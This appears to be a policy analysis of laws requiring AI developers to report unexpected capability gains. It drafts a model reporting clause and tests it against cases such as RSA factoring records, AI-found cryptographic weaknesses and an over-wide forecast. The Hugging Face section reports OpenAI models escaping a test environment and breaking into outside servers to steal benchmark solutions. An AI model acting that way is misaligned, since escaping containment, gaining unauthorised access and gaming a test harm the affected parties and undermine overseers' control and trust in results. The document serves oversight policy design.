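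SB 1047's capability test failed for political reasons, so nobody learned how it would have worked. It had weaknesses, since it didn't specify the benchmarks, the margin or who would do the testing. It also compared every future model with those of 2024, so over time it would have covered more and more unremarkable models. A separate baseline for each model would avoid that problem, but someone would still have to choose the tests.

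American export controls on supercomputers show the danger of fixing a metric permanently. In the 1990s, the controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, so changing the limit no longer helped, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law & AI. AI tests can become obsolete much faster, as when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. A regulator therefore needs authority to replace a test as well as to change its threshold.

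An agency can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but the process is still slow compared with AI development. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposal, collect comments and respond to them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten the process or set a deadline. An agency can also skip steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China.

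The agency also needs clear authority. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Institute cites a 2010 rule in which the Department of Energy defined "small electric motors" as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court deferred to the department. Today the court would choose the better reading itself. If Congress required reports of "unexpected capability gains" and said nothing more, a regulator's 5-point margin would face the same kind of challenge.

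Congress can prevent this by expressly authorising the regulator to define the term. The wording matters, because power to update a computing threshold might not include power to replace it with a capability test. Very broad authority could be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. Under current law, Congress needs only to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices would like a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court kept the existing one. The major questions doctrine also requires clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political significance. A duty to report is less likely to trigger this requirement than a power to license or ban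 models.

Technical standards can be far more detailed than a rule, and the people who build tests can help write them. But many of those people work for the companies the law regulates. A private standards body also generally cannot impose legal duties, so an agency has to adopt each version of a standard separately.

The most durable arrangement would split the rules between a statute and a technical standard. The statute would name the dangerous fields, create the duty, and set a default for each number along with a range within which the agency could change it, such as a margin of 3 to 10 points. The agency could then revise the numbers quickly, and its revisions would be easier to defend under *Loper Bright* or the nondelegation doctrine because Congress had chosen the limits. The technical standard would contain the tasks, scaffolds and scoring methods, and the agency could replace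 it on short notice when models became too capable for it.

State legislatures may not have long to experiment with such a system. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including the reporting of events that "bear on the potential for the model to cause" catastrophic harm. Those events would almost certainly include dangerous capability gains, so the bill would prevent states from filling a gap that it leaves open.

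### Who can revise the thresholds

California reviews its definitions every year but cannot change them without new legislation. By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list omits "critical safety incident", so the review does not have to consider whether the state should be told about capability gains. An earlier draft of the law, SB 53, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

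The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These would also be good criteria for a capability baseline, although computing thresholds satisfy all three more easily than any test of ability.

New York gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, more power than California does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the office can make rules. From 2028, the office must also recommend any changes to the act each year, and its recommendations aren't limited to three definitions as they are in California.

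The European Commission can amend the computing threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. This is quick for legislation. But EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use one to create a new duty to report capability gains.

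The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but never lower them. The Under Secretary would also have to set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. These instructions conflict when training becomes more efficient. If a new training method is ten times as efficient, a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations can match one that previously needed 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The new model may be just as dangerous, but the Under Secretary could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

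A one-way power is a poor model for the margin in a reporting rule, although it protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps expanding its reach and guarantees that Congress decides who comes under the law. A regulator that could only widen the margin could not respond if developers' tests became more precise, or if small gains in some field turned out to be dangerous. The bill's timetable is also too slow for capability tests, since it requires a review only every two years and delays any change by at least 180 days.

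### Outside verifiers and regulators' capacity

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". One of this verifier's duties resembles a trigger for unexpected capability gains. The verifier would have to report to the government within seven days if it determines, in light of "emergent model capabilities" or other new information, that certain earlier findings no longer hold. In effect, new capabilities would be judged against the verifier's own last assessment.

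The trigger is weaker than it looks. The main finding is that the developer has achieved "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which the bill defines as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that becomes twice as good at finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so the verifier could decide that the benefits had grown as much as the risk and report nothing. The seven-day deadline also starts only when the verifier makes its determination, and New York's legislature improved on that wording.

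Verifiers would have better access than most outside testers, including to unredacted records and to staff, but the developer would choose and pay them. The bill tries to keep them honest through conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing their licence. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

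There may also be too few verifiers. The duty to hire one begins a year after the government licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If the Commerce Department took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules, the duty could not begin until about eighteen months after enactment, and if no qualified organisation applied, it would never begin. The bill requires an annual report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage.

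Illinois requires a more modest outside check. According to Skadden, auditors must report whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. Under a capability-reporting law, similar auditors could confirm that a developer ran its scheduled tests, kept the filed model version and met its deadlines, but judging the quality of the tests requires different skills.

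The regulator will need some of those skills too. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It treats how to sort incoming reports as an open question. Funding is one obstacle, and New York addresses it by charging large developers the cost of running its office.

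A small office could read about 300 provisional notices a year, but it would also need to check some of them. A regulator that cannot run tests itself depends on the developer for the baseline, the new result and the explanation of the difference. The regulator could rerun the tests for a random 5% of notices, about 15 a year, instead of repeating them all. A similar number of surprise checks on developers that had reported nothing would make it riskier for developers to stop looking for unexpected gains.

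## A draft clause applied to five cases

Each of the three baselines has gaps that another can partly cover.

| | Pre-release test results | The developer's predictions | Scaling laws and trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is available | After training, before release | Before training | Before training, once someone has fitted a curve |
| How measurable it is | Directly, if later tests use comparable tasks, tools and attempts | Directly, if the forecast gives a range for a named test | Precisely for loss, loosely for dangerous abilities |
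| How a developer can game it | Test weakly to avoid safeguards, or inflate scores to leave no room for a gain | File a range that is too wide or too high | Train for the benchmarks, distort the loss or choose a favourable curve |
| What it misses | Overshoots, and abilities that nobody tested | Abilities that nobody thought to forecast | A jump in one field, or by a company behind the frontier |
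| Who can check it | Anyone with access to the filed version of the model | The regulator, though padding shows only after dozens of results | Anyone, for a public index; auditors, for an internal one |

A clause could use forecasts to detect overshoots, and test results to detect late discoveries and enhancements. Trends are too coarse to determine whether a developer must file a report, but a regulator could use them to choose which forecasts to question.

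### The draft

The following text is an illustration that comes from no law or bill. Its numbers are starting points for an agency to revise.

> (a) This section covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (b) Before training a frontier model, a developer must file a 90% forecast range for its score on each test that the Agency prescribes. Before deploying the model, the developer must file the model's scores without safeguards, which become the baseline. In a domain where the developer runs no valid test, the baseline is the score that people reach without the model. (c) The developer must report a gain in a deployed model if (1) its first score on a test is above the forecast range, or a later score is more than 5 percentage points above the baseline, after allowing for sampling error; and (2) the capability could contribute to serious harm. A gain under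 (1) meets condition (2) unless the developer shows otherwise. (d) An updated model keeps the baseline of the model it came from. The baseline rises only when the developer reports a gain. (e) The developer must send a provisional notice within 7 days of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a gain is reportable. It must send a full report, or withdraw the notice, within 30 days after that.

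The draft names only cyberattacks and weapons because tests for manipulation and loss of control are still immature. It requires two filings to cover both new and released models. The 5-point margin keeps trivial gains out, and the allowance for sampling error excludes most chance results.

The severity condition exempts harmless surprises but makes the developer prove they are harmless, so doubtful cases reach the agency. Updates share one baseline so that a developer cannot split a large gain into small releases to avoid reporting it. The knowledge standard resembles New York's, under which a developer cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its own determination. The deadline has two stages so that the agency gets early notice and the developer has time for a larger test.

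### Claude Fable 5.2 and the industry trend

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index, by the simplest calculation. The draft does not require a report on that ground, because the index is not a test of cyberattacks or weapons. This is the right result, because the size of the excess depends heavily on which trend line the analyst chooses, and a high general score does not identify a danger.

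The list of domains also excludes some striking abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the new models with designing three working electronic devices from scratch, solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Any of these might have surprised the company's staff, but a public safety agency has no obvious use for a report about them.

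Anthropic might still have owed a report under the draft if the model's cyber scores exceeded the company's forecast. If it trained Fable 5.2 further from Fable 5.1, the older model's baseline would apply, and any cyber gain above 5 points would be reportable even if Anthropic had planned it. Anthropic calls the release an upgrade, which could be true whether or not it trained the model this way.

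Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A score for Fable with its safeguards on could greatly understate what the model can do for an approved Mythos customer, or for someone who stole the weights. The draft clause avoids this by requiring scores without safeguards, so one filing covers both products. The clause needs no change for this case.

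### The RSA factoring records

RSA is a widely used encryption method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such numbers as a challenge. According to *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026), Eric Lu announced on X on 3 September 2026 that he had factored the 862-bit RSA-260. It was then the largest RSA number anyone had factored. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude, according to *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

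Lu and Weis each used a released coding agent made by his own employer, so neither was an ordinary user. Lu is an engineer at Cognition, which makes Devin, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies Weis as an Anthropic researcher. Both announced their results directly to the public, Lu in a social media post and Weis on his own website.

The draft would not require a developer to report either record. Factoring a single number produces no percentage score to compare with the baseline. A developer could also argue that factoring a challenge number is not a cyberattack, since it exposes nobody's data. But the lack of a score would also exempt a developer whose agent had factored a key that protects a bank, so the draft has to change whether or not these two records should have been reported.

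There is a reasonable argument that RSA-260 was no surprise. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, quotes Emmanuele Thomé, one of the researchers who set the previous record in 2020, as calling it "certainly feasible". Thomé expected it to take about three times as much computing as that record. RSA-896 is also far smaller than the 2048-bit keys in common use. The run took ten days and about 30 years of computing time on a single graphics processor, and it did not recover a 2048-bit key, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

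However, Ivezic reports that Weis said many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1024-bit keys. The 2020 record took a team several months and thousands of computers. If one employee with an agent can now do more in ten days, the agent may substantially help people who lack such a team, although better hardware probably explains part of the difference.

The redraft adds the words in bold:

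> (a) This section covers cyberattacks, **including ways to break encryption or forge digital signatures,** and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
>
> (c)(1) ... after allowing for sampling error, **or anyone shows that the model can do something of a kind or difficulty that the filing does not record;** and
>
> (e) The developer must send a provisional notice within 7 days of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that a gain is reportable, **or of when a careful developer would have learned those facts from public sources**.

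The change to (c) adapts the specificity and severity test in the FDA's drug rule. Under the new text, Anthropic would probably have owed a provisional notice about RSA-896 unless its filing already recorded an ability of that kind and difficulty. It could have withdrawn the notice by showing that the result did not contribute to serious harm. That seems right, because a short notice takes little effort and lets the agency ask how much of the work the agent did.

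The RSA-260 case is less clear. If Devin ran on another company's model, that company would owe the notice and might first hear of the record from the news. But on 4 September Hall reported that Lu had apparently used no AI, despite conflicting posts from Devin's account. kjfriedo (*Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*) and others reported only later that AI agents had helped. A careful outside company would not have had a reasonable belief on the first day, so its seven days would have started later.

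### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in the preceding months. The companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

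Others also knew something before the statement. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) referred to the companies' disclosures when it urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which the weaknesses do not affect. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something", and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

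The draft would not have required any report, because it covers only "deployed" models and these were unreleased. That is plainly the wrong result. A model can help its own developer find dangerous weaknesses before any customer has used it, and an employee or a thief could misuse it at that stage. The EU's rules have a similar gap if they apply only to models on the market, as some lawyers argued after the Hugging Face incident. The redraft therefore covers unreleased models:

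> (b) ... Before deploying the model **or using it internally for anything except tests,** the developer must file its scores without safeguards, which become the baseline. **Until then, the baseline is the previous model's filing.**
>
> (c) The developer must report a gain in a **frontier model, including one that it has not released,** if: ...
>
> (e) ... **The notice may omit the method until the Agency provides a secure way to send it.**

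The second sentence in (b) is necessary because testers found the weaknesses before the models would have had their own baseline. The addition to (e) prevents the duty from creating a new danger, because an agency that stored every working attack in an ordinary office database would be an attractive target.

Whether the findings were unexpected depends on the earlier filing. In July, Anthropic had already published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. If the earlier filing had recorded those results, it would have been harder to call further cryptographic discoveries unexpected in kind. But weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet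 are more serious, so Anthropic would still have had to report under the "difficulty" wording, or at least explain why the new work was no harder than the old.

That last point exposes a flaw in the redraft, since a weakness in an important system is not necessarily harder to find than one in an obscure system. The FDA's term is "severity", and it would be safer to use it here:

> (c)(1) ... something of a kind, difficulty **or severity** that the filing does not record; and

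The NSA wrote that the findings, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. In a separate joint statement, officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible because researchers expect attacks to improve, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A severity condition that required imminent harm would therefore have excluded the findings, while "could contribute to serious harm" includes them.

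Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses without citing any legal duty, so the redrafted clause might have made little difference to when the government learned of them, but it could have given officials more information. A flaw report identifies the cryptography to replace, while a capability-gain report would also include which model found the flaw, who can use that model and what it could do before. The companies may have volunteered this information, but outsiders cannot tell, and without the discovery dates they cannot check how promptly the companies reported.

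The change would burden developers, who test many experimental versions that they never release, some of which will briefly exceed a baseline. Limiting the duty to frontier models and adding a severity requirement would exclude many of these versions, but a company that trains constantly would still have to monitor its own research more closely than any current American law requires.

### The Hugging Face incident

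In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. This was mainly a failure of behaviour and containment. To prevent it, staff would have had to respond to what the models were doing, regardless of their test scores.

The original draft would not have required a report of the break-in, because the research model was unreleased and an intrusion is not a test score. The redraft covers unreleased models and anything that "anyone shows" a model can do. It is unclear whether that includes something a model does by itself during an incident, so the text needs three more words:

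> (c)(1) ... or anyone **or any incident** shows that the model can do something of a kind, difficulty or severity that the filing does not record; and

OpenAI would then have had to compare the break-in with its filing. If the filing recorded that OpenAI's models could take over a well-run company's servers without human help, OpenAI would have had no gain to report. If it recorded only success on isolated exercises, the break-in would have been evidence of a greater ability, and OpenAI would have had to report it.

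Relying on this comparison would be a mistake. The most important fact to report was that the models had left their test environment, which would have been just as urgent if OpenAI had forecast their hacking ability perfectly. A capability clause is also slower. The warning signs in May concerned models reaching the internet, which takes little ability, so they probably would not have exceeded any baseline.

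Test scores could even have triggered the clause for the wrong reason. The models broke in to obtain a benchmark's solutions. If a scorer had counted stolen answers as solved tasks, the result might have exceeded OpenAI's forecast and led to a report of a skill the models had not shown, with no mention of the theft. The agency's scoring rules would have to exclude such answers, and the law would need a separate trigger for behaviour. A final paragraph would prevent a developer from arguing that the capability clause replaces it:

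> **(f) This section does not limit any duty to report loss of control, deception or unauthorised access.**

### A forecast that is too wide

Suppose a developer's last model solved 35% of the tasks on a prescribed cyber test. Before training its successor, the developer files a 90% forecast range of 10% to 95%. The new model solves 90%. The draft requires no report because the score is within the range, even though it is 55 points higher than the last model's. This is the wrong result, and the developer could repeat it with every model by filing a range this wide.

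Scoring the forecast would penalise the developer for its width, but only after the result and perhaps only lightly. The clause also needs an immediate consequence:

> (b) Before training a frontier model, a developer must file a 90% forecast range, **no wider than 30 percentage points,** for its score on each test that the Agency prescribes. **If the range is wider, its top falls to 5 points above the previous model's score.**

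The top of the invented developer's range would fall from 95 to 40, making its score of 90 reportable. A developer that was honestly unsure about a new training method would face the same result, which is acceptable because a provisional notice is not an accusation.

The developer could respond with a range of 65 to 95, which is narrow enough to be valid and high enough to include the result, so it would not have to report a leap afterward. But the agency would then know before training began that the developer expected its next model to score at least 65, up from 35 for its last one. The agency could ask why and prepare for such a model.

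If the developer filed a range of 65 to 95 for every model regardless of its plans, the agency would soon learn nothing from the announcements and would have to rely on forecast scoring to detect the pattern.

### The case for harm and behaviour triggers alone

Four of the five cases required changes to the draft, and one of those changes then had to be corrected. A critic could fairly conclude that the idea itself is flawed. On this view, legislators should require reports when a model causes harm or misbehaves, regardless of whether its capabilities were expected.

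The main argument for this is that surprise depends on the developer's forecast, while the public cares about danger. Suppose a developer correctly predicts in its filing that its next model will break widely used cryptography. The clause requires no report when the model does so, because the ability was expected. A developer that was worse at forecasting might have to report a model half as dangerous. Harm and behaviour triggers avoid this perverse result, since a break-in is reportable whether or not anyone predicted it.

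They are also much simpler. A regulator can investigate whether a model entered someone else's servers without first settling the number of tasks, the scaffold, the compute per attempt and the baseline version. Developers would not have to preserve old models for later comparison. Companies could still dispute the meaning of "loss of control", but courts have long experience of deciding what happened and almost none of deciding whether a test elicited a model's full ability.

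A surprise trigger may even reduce what companies know, because it gives them a reason not to test, and requiring scheduled tests encourages them to do only the minimum. Testing alone does not set off a harm trigger, and a company that finds a danger early may prevent the harm it would otherwise have to report.

Critics can also point to drug sponsors, who have clear documents to compare events with and still filed so many uninformative reports that FDA officials complained. AI capabilities change faster than the known effects of a drug, and most forecasters have underestimated them, so overshoots could become routine. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses without a surprise trigger requiring them to. A legal duty might replace open conversations between researchers and officials with cautious documents edited by lawyers.

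The Hugging Face incident is the only one of the five cases in which a model intruded on outsiders, and a behaviour trigger suits it better than any baseline. The Fable 5.2 result needed no report, the factoring records were public immediately, and the problem of the over-wide forecast arises only because the clause requires forecasts. In the remaining case, the government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses without the clause.

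This is a strong case, but it relies heavily on two companies having chosen to report. The cryptographic findings had caused no known harm when the companies disclosed them, and their statement describes no misbehaviour by a model. A law with only harm and behaviour triggers would have let either company keep the findings secret. The government might then have learned about the weaknesses only after an adversary had exploited them, possibly for years and too late to protect the data already collected. Two voluntary reports are weak evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money, close to a release or on poor terms with the government.

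The objection about accurately predicted dangers is correct, though, and no margin can answer it. The law also needs a list of dangerous capabilities that developers must report whether or not they expected them, as the AI Incident Reporting Act proposes. Such a list would probably have covered the cryptographic weaknesses without needing a forecast or baseline, provided it applied to unreleased models. A surprise trigger would then only need to alert the government when a reported capability becomes much greater than the report described.
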